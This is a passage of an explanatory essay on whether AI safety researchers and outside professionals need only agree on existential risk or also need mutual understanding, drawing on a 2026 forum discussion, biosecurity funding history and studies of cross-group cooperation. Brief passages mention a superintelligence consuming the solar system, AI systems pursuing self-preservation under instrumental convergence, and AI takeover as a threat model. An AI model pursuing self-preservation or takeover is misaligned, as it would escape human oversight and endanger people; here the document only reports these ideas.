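# Agreement on Existential Risk or Mutual Understanding: What AI Safety Communities and Outside Professionals Need in Order to Work Together

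## Who the two groups are and what they disagree about

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It developed among a small circle of researchers, philosophers and bloggers, many of whom knew one another. The field now also needs lawyers who can draft a bill, officials who know which department will block it, and managers who can keep an organisation running. Some people in the field think that professionals who want to help need only take seriously the possibility that AI might cause a catastrophe, and can otherwise work as before. Others think that these professionals and the AI safety community must also come to understand and respect each other, and that this will not happen by itself. The forum post *AI safety acculturation is neglected* put forward this second view in August 2026.

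### The risk and the people around it

The field's main fear is existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes human extinction, but also a world where people survive and permanently lose the chance of anything better. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The worry is older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed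 a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of the probability vary widely. In a 2023 survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but some respondents gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

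Two overlapping movements, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA), turned this worry into a field. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, the forum where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and wrote at length about machines that improve themselves beyond human control. EA, which tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, supplied staff and a large share of the money. Its best-known funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Transformer, an online publication about AI, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

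Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Working within a close community saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that strangers have to be checked, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". But the closeness also puts people off. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, calls the community insular, with its own terminology, sources and goals. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reviews criticisms from other scholars, who object that the community's ties to EA and rationalism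 produce ideological sameness and exclude other voices.

The AI safety community is insular, but its members disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from ours. A newcomer who "agrees with the AI safety community" is therefore agreeing with a rather loose set of views.

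The other group is outside professionals, people with established careers in law, government, management or academia who come to AI safety late or help because someone asks them to. They began to arrive in large numbers only after 2022. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study, drew on interviews with 18 people who were trying to move into the field and had an average of 15 years of experience. Some of them attributed the influx to wider public discussion of AI risk and to job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, a web developer describes watching a video in late 2025 about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and volunteering soon afterwards. In *Building the field of AI safety*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Gertler (2026) writes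 that the field needs more than researchers and points readers to communications, operations and strategy. Many people belong to both groups, and a software engineer who has read LessWrong for a decade may not fit either label well.

### Agreement, understanding, respect and shared culture

When people in AI safety say a newcomer "gets it", they can mean several different things. These often occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another.

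*Agreement on the risk* means that both sides accept that AI could cause a catastrophe worth preventing, whatever else they believe. People can agree on this while knowing very little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those emailed. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. This agreement can also be shallow. In the same survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both with that and with the statement that researchers should be concerned.

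*Mutual understanding* is more demanding because each side must be able to state the other's beliefs, reasons and working methods in a way that the other accepts. Some rationalists practise this with an "ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to present an opponent's view as convincingly as the opponent would. One debater prepared this way to debate the economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic about AI risk, and explained in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* that the aim was to see clearly what there was to argue against. The debater could restate Hanson's position but still rejected it.

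*Mutual respect* here means that each side treats the other's expertise as a reason to revise its own plans. A director who strikes a clause from a draft bill on the advice of the organisation's lawyer, without understanding the legal reasoning, respects the lawyer in this sense, even if the lawyer thinks fears about AI are overblown. This respect is sometimes missing. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, who had more than 20 years of experience in public health, had heard from several people in AI safety that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for the work. Yet the commenter had designed responses to new problems with too little information, which is close to what people in AI safety say they need.

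*Shared culture* covers vocabulary, manners, reading and social life. Hanson is an example of someone who shares the culture without agreeing about existential risk. He shared a blog with Yudkowsky and had argued with him about AI for over a decade, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he still held that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

People can also understand and respect each other without agreeing. Two teams that disagree about the future of AI wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). One team expects superintelligence to be possible within a decade, while the other expects AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did.

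### The case that agreement is enough

The first attraction of this position is how little training it requires. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a forum post from 2026, argues that mid-career people already have the skills the field lacks and could learn the AI safety part reasonably well from about a week's reading and a weekend workshop. It takes as its model an event called Praxis, whose organisers looked up the most successful competitive debaters of the past decade, invited them directly, sent them some reading and gave them two days of talks and discussion. The post advises against explaining the field's internal camps, arguing that people who leave motivated will learn about them later on their own.

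Outreach that takes little time per person matters because so many people have yet to hear the argument. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, holds that most policymakers do not know about extinction risk from AI, and that policy organisations have wasted effort on seeming respectable because they thought policymakers needed to be persuaded rather than informed. Alfour is behind the outreach plan of ControlAI, a campaign group, and so has a stake in this diagnosis. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers in the world have never had a serious conversation on the subject. *A proposed strategy* puts the size of the AI safety field at 1,100 to a few thousand people. If these estimates are roughly right, hundreds of policymakers hear nothing during the months spent getting to know a handful.

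The position also rests on the fact that people can work together without learning each other's jobs, as a hospital's surgeons and accountants do. On this view, a lawyer who believes the danger is real should go on working as a lawyer among other lawyers, keeping the habits and contacts that made their help valuable. Acculturation might even do harm if it turned a credible outsider into another member of a community that many officials already find strange.

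### The case that understanding is also needed

Defenders of the second position can grant most of this. They object that two people may agree that a danger exists and still not know what to do about it or what to expect of each other. Working together means predicting a colleague's behaviour, noticing their mistakes and taking correction from someone whose reasons are not obvious.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made John Sherman its Director of Public Engagement. Sherman was a video producer whom a 2023 article by Yudkowsky had convinced of the danger of AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast on which he had said that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories and burning them down. Sherman said that he regretted the language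 and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. He and his employer agreed about the risk but disagreed about what a person who believes in it may say in public, and apparently neither foresaw this disagreement.

Correcting mistakes is even harder. A lawyer who does not know why researchers fear a particular kind of system cannot tell which clause of a bill matters most and which one to trade away. The researchers may not be able to tell whether the lawyer's "that will never pass" reflects a fact about the legislature or habitual caution. As a result, they can produce a bad bill even if they all fully accept the risk.

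The subject itself gives reason to expect this kind of friction. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, because there is no chance to learn from the error, and that humanity cannot necessarily rely on institutions and policies developed to manage other dangers. A civil servant's experience comes from those institutions, so someone who accepts Bostrom's argument may see twenty years in government as training for the wrong problem. The civil servant, in turn, may think the argument shows ignorance of how things get done. Even the basic term needs translating. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research centre, suggested that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because "existential risk" is jargon.

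Some professionals, too, criticize the idea of everyone doing their own job. A lawyer in Transformer complained that the law tends to regulate first and leave implementation for later, and feared that AI safety researchers do the same when they spend years on research and hope that policy will follow. Someone who understands both research and policy has to connect them.

One commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* doubted that the week of reading would suffice. The commenter wrote that people can pick up a shallow version of another outlook alone, but most need support to step into a different way of seeing the world. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn on their site AI as Normal Technology that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. This difficulty is a reason for deliberate effort, but it also counts against the position, because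 few of the people whose help the field wants will ever achieve something so hard.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "working together" as one activity. *Lending a name* is the least demanding form. A scientist who signed the 2023 statement endorsed one sentence and took on no further duties, so mutual understanding seems unlikely to have added anything. *Performing a defined task*, such as reviewing a contract or filling a post, requires somewhat more, because both sides agree beforehand on what a good result looks like. Problems start when they cannot agree because the client does not know enough about the professional's work to describe what is wanted.

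*Working in one team* removes that safeguard. Tasks change from week to week, colleagues have to interpret half-finished instructions, and a misreading can go unnoticed for a long time. *Sharing decisions about strategy or money* goes further, since the partners choose which dangers to work on and whose projects to fund. Partners who loosely agree that "AI could be catastrophic" may have different catastrophes in mind, such as a machine takeover and the collapse of public services, and they have to rank the two when they set a budget. These decisions matter a great deal because a few EA-linked donors provide so much of the field's money.

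Evidence for the agreement position would be cases in which outsiders received little more than a short briefing, then signed, drafted or voted in a way that made a difference. The evidence would be stronger if their work turned out about as well as that of people who knew the community closely. Evidence for the mutual understanding position would be joint work that failed even though everyone involved accepted the risk, provided that someone can identify the misunderstanding responsible. Stronger evidence would be good joint work by people who understood one another but never agreed about the risk, because agreement could not explain the success.

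Most real cases are less clear-cut. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation said it had received 670 applications for a single post, so a lawyer it rejected may only have faced long odds. Applicants for funding can appear to agree with funders and understand them just by learning the vocabulary funders like. A campaign that counts the officials it has convinced measures agreement, but not whether any of them acted differently as a result.

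## Rationalists and policy professionals in a shared office, 2026

Commenters argued over the two views under *AI safety acculturation is neglected*, a post by the LessWrong user jenn from 24 August 2026. The post concerns an AI safety co-working space with two kinds of regulars. Some have thought seriously about AI risk since before 2022. They know how the field's funding works, at least a little of the Sequences (Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning), and the conferences at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue popular with rationalists. Others have worked for many years in industry or government and only recently decided to work on AI. jenn calls the first group "rationalists" and the second "professionals", but grants that many people fall in between.

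Some readers misunderstood the word "professionals". A 63-year-old former Google engineer, now an independent safety researcher, claimed to belong to both groups and saw no conflict between them. jenn then explained that the newcomers came mostly from consulting, public policy, procurement and non-profit advocacy, and that rationalists usually find programmers easier to talk to. The gap in this office is therefore between people used to arguing from explicit premises and people used to getting things done through institutions.

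### Friction in the office

jenn's complaint is that everyone seems to expect the two groups to grow together if they share a room for long enough. In jenn's experience each side holds assumptions that nobody mentions until somebody violates one, and the awkwardness that follows can drive people further apart.

In one facilitated discussion about feelings toward AI safety, some participants spoke of "existential terror" at the thought that everyone they loved might be dead in ten years. Others said they felt inspired by the driven and intelligent people around them. These remarks suggest different ideas about what to say in front of colleagues. They do not reveal different beliefs about the risk, since, as a commenter pointed out, one person can feel both terror and inspiration. A former official might hear the talk of terror as a loss of composure, while a frightened researcher might suspect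 that the cheerful speaker had not absorbed the argument.

At a small policy meeting on the scenario *AI 2040*, most of the people there could not take the idea of property rights in space seriously, because it sounded to them like "some sort of demented libertarian fever dream".

The idea of dividing up galaxies is easier to follow when the reasoning behind it is explained. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by the team behind *AI 2027*, is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. After that, humanity can use the resources of other stars, and somebody has to decide who owns them. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong, the scenario distributes claims widely and lets people sell them, so those who were already rich can buy other people's galaxies.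 The critic acknowledges that AI Futures Project is also worried about the present. If people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they will spend the most dangerous years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risk. An official who has allocated fishing quotas would recognise that problem, but only after accepting that galaxies might be allocated within a few decades.

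Some rationalists also reject the idea. *On Owning Galaxies*, also on LessWrong, attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies to a lack of imagination about the future. jenn describes the meeting in one sentence and doesn't report anyone's arguments, so the people in the room may have had a considered objection or may simply have found the subject ridiculous.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the space material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement. They worried that discussing which type of auction should settle who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. The material came up anyway in jenn's office. A reader on AI Futures Project's blog thought the main text also had a political problem. The reader wrote that politicians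 see AI and China as separate issues, and that a frightened government might simply take over the AI companies, an option missing from the scenario. People with political experience could supply corrections like this, if the space material hasn't already put them off.

jenn's last example is the post itself. Sharing it in the office's chat channel felt like a moderate breach of professional norms, and jenn was anxious that it might alienate people further.

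This evidence is thin. jenn belongs to one of the two groups in a single office and admits to holding "only half the puzzle pieces". The examples show discomfort among people who mostly accept that the risk is real, but none shows a bill, project or hire that went wrong because of that discomfort.

jenn's remedies are modest. One person at a time could sit down for an hour, perhaps over lunch, and answer questions about what made them care about AI safety and what work they are proudest of. Rationalists could run sessions on their favourite concepts. One is "ask versus guess culture", the difference between people who make requests freely and accept a refusal, and people who hint until they are fairly sure of a yes. Another is "steelmanning", which means stating the strongest version of a view one rejects, and a third is "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that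 would change both their minds. jenn also offered to host a session on the odd things rationalists tend to believe, with a promise not to get angry at the questions, and wished for a professional who would do the same. At least two commenters volunteered.

The plan broke down over what professionals might teach in return. jenn thought their competence was mostly tacit, learned by practice and hard to put into words. They might tell war stories, but jenn suspected that professional manners allow those only in small groups or on stage at an expensive conference. jenn doubted that even the complete written list would create enough trust for the groups to do good work together.

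### Whether taking the risk seriously is enough

One commenter thought that the professionals had little to learn and that the rationalists should be the ones to adapt, because people become professionals all the time, whereas well under 1% of the population has the personality to become a rationalist. The commenter thought it would be enough for many professionals to understand existential risk and take it seriously, and called this the "80/20", the small share of the effort that brings most of the benefit.

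Another commenter replied that this missed the point. Understanding the risk is important, they said, but working together also takes mutual understanding and respect, and it is a problem if every conversation with the other group feels weird and off-putting. They added that communication "can never rest on one side". They also disputed that rationalists can easily turn professional, arguing that much of professional culture is the culture of people who are not autistic, and that people cannot change whether they are autistic. According to an analysis that someone else linked, 6% to 8% of rationalists have a formal autism diagnosis. That is far above the general rate but still a small minority, so autism can explain only part of the gap.

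The two commenters disagree less than they seem to. The first does ask for understanding, but only from the rationalists. This can work when one side is able to learn about the other, as lobbyists learn how legislators think even though few legislators study lobbyists in return. But jenn could not find out what the professionals knew. According to jenn, a skilled professional would solve a problem like this one without leaving any public document, so a rationalist who learns by reading has nothing to study. Even if only the rationalists adapted, they would need the professionals' help, at least at the start. Neither commenter named a joint project that had succeeded or failed for the reason they gave.

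A third participant wanted to drop the talk of culture and tell people, often, when they hold wrong beliefs or fail to take something seriously, because reasonable people respond to reasonable arguments. jenn agreed that professionals tend to be reasonable, but said they have no reason to take a disagreement seriously from someone who has not built rapport or shown any grasp of their framework. jenn added that no clear argument for worrying about space property rights, or about global catastrophe from AI, fits into two sentences of casual conversation, and a longer argument needs a listener willing to sit through it. This problem is about attention more than culture, and it also applies to the "agreement is enough" view, since people have to listen to an argument before it can persuade them.

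Blunt disagreement can still be useful. jenn had written that a smart policy person working on export controls was at least not proposing something the rationalists would find pointless. A commenter called this obviously false, arguing that such people typically speed up the race between countries and ignore the possibility that AI development may have to stop altogether. If the commenter is right, the two groups disagree about strategy, and shared lunches will not resolve that disagreement, though they might bring it into the open.

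### What the professionals advised

Several people with government or military experience answered jenn's call for the other half of the puzzle. They chose to read and comment on a rationalist post, so they are probably friendlier and more curious than the average official.

In a first comment on LessWrong, a British policy professional advised jenn that "everyone should see less of each other". The commenter spends half their working life giving candid, off-the-record advice on how to get things done in government, such as when the Civil Service is needed and how to use ministers' special advisers. In the commenter's view, it does not help if the people who can deliver a policy discover how culturally distant its advocates are. The two sides should concentrate on the outcomes they both want, without being too prescriptive about how to reach them. The commenter had noticed that interest groups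 often fixate on one policy when another would get them the same result.

Another commenter had seen a shared office cause friction. When LISA, the main AI safety co-working space in London, rented desks from the office company WeWork, its organisers received constant complaints about members who walked around without shoes and napped on the shared sofas, even though the members and their neighbours were not trying to work together. The commenter suggested separate rooms for rationalists and policy people, with visitors following the customs of the room they enter and everybody mixing on Fridays. The theory is that people learn to appreciate a foreign culture more easily when they do not have to put up with it all day.

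*Make More Grayspaces*, an essay by a former curriculum director at the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguishes grayspaces from diplomatic communities. A grayspace gradually turns newcomers into members of a culture, as a beginners' class at a martial arts school does. In a diplomatic community, people from different cultures are meant to communicate and cooperate without leaving their own. jenn's sessions on rationalist concepts lean a little towards being a grayspace. The two-room plan is closer to diplomacy, and it would suit professionals whose value depends on staying credible to other professionals.

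The British adviser did not mention that two groups can pursue a shared outcome from separate buildings only if someone has already established that they share it. A person who wants to halt AI development may not want the same outcome as a person who wants to keep their country's AI ahead of China's. The adviser's own job also suggests that groups can work apart because intermediaries understand both sides, so mutual understanding is still necessary, but fewer people need to have it.

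A commenter with many friends and colleagues in and around Australian government thought there was too little time for the groups to stay apart, and recommended private, one-to-one relationships, including lunches where people talk about something other than AI. The way to raise the subject of extreme outcomes in government is to start with lesser worries. A senior health official who is anxious about legal liability for AI in radiography will hardly engage with job losses from AI, and the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence "may as well not even register". Sympathetic officials warn enthusiasts who bring up distant galaxies never to do so near anyone with the title of Secretary. The officials' goal for the quarter might be to get one cabinet member to try Fable 5, an Anthropic model.

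The same commenter had seen one tactic work well, a "spokesman/nerd team". Somebody at ease among professionals leads the meeting and handles the courtesies, then defers to a specialist on the details. The specialist's more extreme ideas are still discussed, usually in a part of the meeting marked as speculative. The method spares the specialist from passing as an official and the spokesman from mastering the technical argument. But the two have to understand each other well, because the spokesman must know which of the specialist's points cannot be dropped.

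People who start with smaller worries can also fall into a habit of never raising the larger ones. Another commenter quoted the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who has apologised for softening his public writing in this way. The spokesman may also misjudge what an audience will tolerate. Someone trying to persuade mathematicians had heard that the project should avoid the LessWrong name "like the plague", while another commenter passed on a report that a speaker in Washington assumed everyone there had read the site.

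An officer retiring after 20 years in the US Army questioned whether the two cultures differ as much as jenn thought. In the Army, whether people ask or guess depends on rank, since they can ask a peer but guess what a superior wants. Intelligence staff practise something like steelmanning when they set out an enemy's "most likely" and "most dangerous" courses of action. In place of double crux, planners separate facts from assumptions, and a good staff presents an assumption only with a way of gathering the information that would turn it into a fact. The officer acknowledged that these equivalents are imperfect. Planning for an enemy's most dangerous move does not require anyone to find the enemy's reasons persuasive, and double crux needs two people both willing to change their minds. Still, a rationalist who knew of these habits could use them to explain a good deal to the officer in a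 few minutes.

The officer also denied that this knowledge is tacit, saying that the Army writes its methods down in an extensive doctrine and that experience is needed only to learn when to ignore it. Armies may be unusual in this, and the officer claimed to know less about other professions. On the EA Forum copy of the post, a commenter from a traditional international organisation sided with jenn, writing that people get a feel, through long exposure, for which proposals will survive an institution's internal processes and where real influence differs from formal authority. To bring this knowledge out, the commenter suggested asking people from different backgrounds how a concrete AI policy proposal would fare inside a real institution. If the participants had tried this with *AI 2040*, they might have discussed which ministry would sign the treaty instead of discussing galaxies. The suggestion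 seems the most promising idea in either discussion, because participants would learn about each other by doing some of the work they hope to share.

### When one side controls the money

After listing the remedies, jenn wondered whether culture was the real source of tension. Rationalists control access to much of the money for work on catastrophic risks, and jenn felt that one could not say this aloud. If a funder explains what it looks for, applicants can learn the vocabulary it likes even if they don't share its views. If it does not explain, it may turn away professionals who agree with it but do not know how to show it.

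jenn feared a state of affairs in which professionals adopt rationalist frameworks because the money is there, grumble in private, and do not fully intend to do what their applications promise. Rationalists, for their part, would have to squeeze their ideas into professional language that loses some of the meaning. A lawyer's comment in Transformer describes a milder version. In the lawyer's experience, people build their accounts of how their work will do good to suit a particular funder, for instance one that wants a certain number of people to convert to full-time AI safety work. Such an account need not be a lie, but it is poor evidence of what its writer would do once the grant ran out.

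jenn found a precedent in the animal welfare movement, which had held a conference in town with about 500 attendees, around a third of them effective altruists (EAs). At a mixer jenn hosted, a longtime EA recalled that the wider movement had once been cool towards EAs. As people realised how much of the funding EAs controlled, they became more welcoming and adopted more EA ways of thinking, with some resentment. jenn's example of someone left out is the owner of a local donkey sanctuary, who thinks the work is obviously worthwhile but cannot interest funders who look for the most good per dollar.

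Critics of EA are harsher. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, argues that EA-guided ratings groups have become "king-makers" in animal advocacy, promoting the organisations they judge effective and partly defunding others. EcoLit Books' *Book Review* of the essay collection *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* recounts complaints from a 2020 animal rights conference, including that sanctuaries had lost funding because feeding and caring for animals counted as "ineffective". Chappell (2023), in *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, replied that the editors were in effect faulting the evaluators for being too focused on helping animals. A respondent in the forum discussion *How prominent is EA in animal advocacy* thought the book captures how advocates feel about EA but often wrongly assumes that EA's money would otherwise have gone to the groups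 that complain.

None of this establishes how many advocates only pretended to be persuaded, and jenn's version is one person's recollection at a party. jenn also points out that the comparison is limited, because EAs bought their influence in a movement that other people had built, whereas rationalists largely founded AI safety. This makes the rationalists' gatekeeping stronger and possibly more resented. But professionals have things that rationalists cannot buy, such as long-standing relationships and knowledge of how to get important organisations to act. Other funders may also enter the field, but jenn worried that they would produce parallel communities that never work in the same room.

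### The biosecurity precedent

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, is a closer comparison, and a commenter raised it in jenn's thread. It was an established field with its own experts when Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, entered it with an interest in the worst cases. In a talk, *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Claire Zabel, then a program officer there, defined these "global catastrophic biological risks" as risks that could derail or destroy human civilisation in the long term.

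In April 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether "splashy philanthropy" would draw the field towards the wrong risks. She argued that biosecurity covers everything from natural disease and laboratory accidents to deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely of these. Yet Open Philanthropy's money was taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity. *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, an EA Forum discussion of the article, quotes her complaint that the funder's rise had "outrun academic scrutiny of its impacts". According to a commenter's summary, Lentzos pointed to single grants of $16 million, $12 million and $3.5 million. The unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons,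 had about $1 million a year.

The grants look smaller next to federal spending. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, an early review of the field, put US federal spending on biosecurity at nearly $6 billion in 2012 and called philanthropic involvement quite limited. The three grants together equal about 0.5% of that sum. But the federal figure covers many kinds of work, and Lentzos was writing about a small international policy community, where a few million dollars can determine what a large share of the experts work on. Open Philanthropy also funded work that wasn't about extreme scenarios. A statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) records earlier grants to improve biosecurity and to foster a Global Health Security Index.

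In her 2018 talk, Zabel had already acknowledged part of the problem. She thought it "very reasonable" for sceptics to worry that speculative concerns would divert effort from people who are suffering now. She also worried that people would take her organisation's funding as a strong endorsement of career paths it did not yet understand well. But she saw real interest among established researchers, many of whom had submitted articles to a special issue of the journal Health Security on catastrophic risks. Her organisation had also begun to fund early-career people who were "relatively value aligned" with its view, and had accepted six. Choosing people who already agree is one way to avoid insincere applications, but it does little to bring in people who think differently.

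On the EA Forum, an adviser to philanthropists found Lentzos's position inconsistent, since she seemed to lament the loss of highly intelligent researchers while treating them as easily swayed by money. The adviser suggested that the arguments might have persuaded them. The person who started the discussion had heard more mixed views in private from biosecurity researchers, who were excited about a major new funder but uneasy about how suddenly it had changed which research could get money. Some established researchers had shifted to catastrophic risks, and the view seemed to be that these were a valid concern but shouldn't overwhelm everything else. The poster withheld details so that people would keep speaking freely, and suspected that Lentzos wrote partly to show that one could criticise Open Philanthropy without being punished.

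Because the grants and the arguments reached the researchers together, an outsider cannot tell which changed the research, and even the researchers may not know. Lentzos's disagreement was older than this dispute. In *Ignore Bill Gates*, Lentzos (2017) objected when Gates turned public attention to bioterrorism. She considered terrorists unlikely to use powerful biological weapons, and a forum commenter took her concern to be that such talk would distract from states. A better relationship with Open Philanthropy would not by itself have changed her mind about bioterrorism.

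In a later assessment from inside the EA network, Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for 80,000 Hours after the COVID-19 pandemic and published their answers anonymously. Some of the experts were effective altruists and some were not. One described people in the field who insult pathogen researchers and public health workers and then complain that these groups will not engage. The expert had found the same groups enthusiastic and willing to adapt their practices when approached as collaborators. The expert also said that newcomers often assumed public health researchers were too short-sighted to address the worst risks, when the researchers had tried and either the measures had disappointing results or nobody would pay for them. This is better evidence for the value of mutual respect than anything in jenn's office, because it describes how a lack of respect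 harms the work by leading people to reinvent existing solutions or design measures that governments will not adopt, though it is still only one anonymous expert's experience.

Other interviewees disagreed about whether the two kinds of risk call for different work. One thought that investments against the largest pandemics should mostly be those that also help with small and medium-sized ones, since the same systems respond to both. If so, EA funders and public health officials could share a programme without agreeing on which danger matters more. Another was "witheringly sceptical" of incremental measures such as hiring more doctors, and favoured interventions that would turn a threat capable of killing billions into one that kills far fewer. What someone with this view and a hospital administrator can do together depends heavily on what the administrator believes about extreme risk. A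 third expert thought the field was not sensitive enough to scale, but also saw groupthink among effective altruists, and thought they needed to spend time with established institutions and learn why people there do things as they do. The expert said there is usually a logic to it, even if one still disagrees afterwards.

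## Cooperation between experts and outsiders before AI

Sociologists, historians and lawyers were studying how people who think differently work together long before anyone asked how AI safety researchers should deal with civil servants. Much of their research suggests that people need surprisingly little common ground to cooperate. Zoologists in California, for example, got useful specimens from trappers who cared only about the price of a skin. But cooperation can fail when experts ignore what outsiders know, which is partly why British scientists gave sheep farmers bad advice after the Chernobyl accident.

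### Shared objects and shared procedures

Annie Alexander, a wealthy amateur naturalist, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) used letters and field notebooks to study how the museum produced science with help from so many non-scientists. Alexander wanted a record of California's animals before settlement destroyed them. Joseph Grinnell, the first director, wanted evidence for a theory of how environmental change drives natural selection. Amateur collectors enjoyed expeditions and cared about conservation, university administrators wanted prestige, and trappers wanted to be paid.

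Grinnell needed to know exactly where and when each animal had lived, over decades, and could not do all the collecting himself, so he wrote detailed instructions for others. Collectors had to number everything from a trip in one series, record the place of capture, including the altitude and county, and take full notes even on things that seemed unimportant. He explained how to collect but not why, so amateurs could follow the instructions without knowing anything about evolution, and professionals could still use their notebooks.

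Star and Griesemer also described "boundary objects", which are flexible enough to suit the purposes of each group that uses them but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. A museum collection is one, since people can borrow from it without agreeing on what the specimens are for. The idea of a species is another, because it is vague enough to fit many individual animals. A third was the state of California, whose outline collectors filled with trails and campsites on their maps and biologists filled with ecological "life zones" on theirs. The last type is the standard form, which people use to record the same kinds of information at every site.

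The two authors concluded from this that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work." This conclusion fits the trappers best. Alexander complained that it was next to impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull, and that the extra care she demanded in skinning bothered a trapper called Knowles. The museum did not have to interest Knowles in evolution, because it could pay for what he brought in and anyone could see a broken skull on delivery.

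The conclusion fits the other participants less well. As Star and Griesemer acknowledge, most of them shared the goal of preserving California's nature. Grinnell also understood his partners better than the theory requires. When Alexander was upset that the university's president had measured her contribution in dollars, Grinnell wrote back that this was only natural, since money was the common standard and made most of their work possible. He could calm her because he knew how both she and the president saw the museum. Star and Griesemer also admit that their account has a "managerial bias". The university kept the administrators' papers in its central archives, but the amateur collectors' records are scattered, and any trappers who thought the terms unfair may have left no letters about it.

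Groups within physics cooperate in a similar way. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate journals and conferences, and they often disagree about what exists and what counts as proof. In *Trading Zone*, Galison compares them to peoples with different cultures who trade. His example comes from a valley in Colombia, where some peasants believed that a godparent could hide a banknote during a baptism so that the note received the blessing instead of the child. They expected the note to return to its owner after being spent and bring other notes with it. The landowners did not believe this, but a peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop. A "trading zone" is a setting where groups can exchange things without agreeing on what those things mean.

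Early research on the electron shows that scientists can use the same experiments to test their theories even when they disagree about basic concepts. Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein had different theories of the electron's mass. Abraham and Lorentz thought that it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein started from how people measure space and time. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, later argued that the older and newer concepts of mass were so different that physicists could measure both in the same way only at low speeds. Yet Kaufmann and Bucherer measured the mass of very fast electrons by sending them through electric and magnetic fields, and all four theorists accepted that the results bore on their theories. After seeing Kaufmann's figures, Lorentz wrote that he must abandon his hypothesis. Einstein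 doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but worked out predictions for him to test.

Groups that trade for long enough may develop a simplified common language, which linguists call a pidgin. Galison found an equivalent in a 1960s textbook on quantum field theory. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote one volume for experimenters and another for theorists. The first gives rules for calculating what happens when particles collide and leaves out many of the proofs. The main symbol describes a single particle in the first volume but a field that can create and destroy particles in the second. Experimenters could use the rules without learning the deeper theory, but only because Bjorken and Drell knew the theory and had worked out what experimenters needed.

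### Agreement on the result

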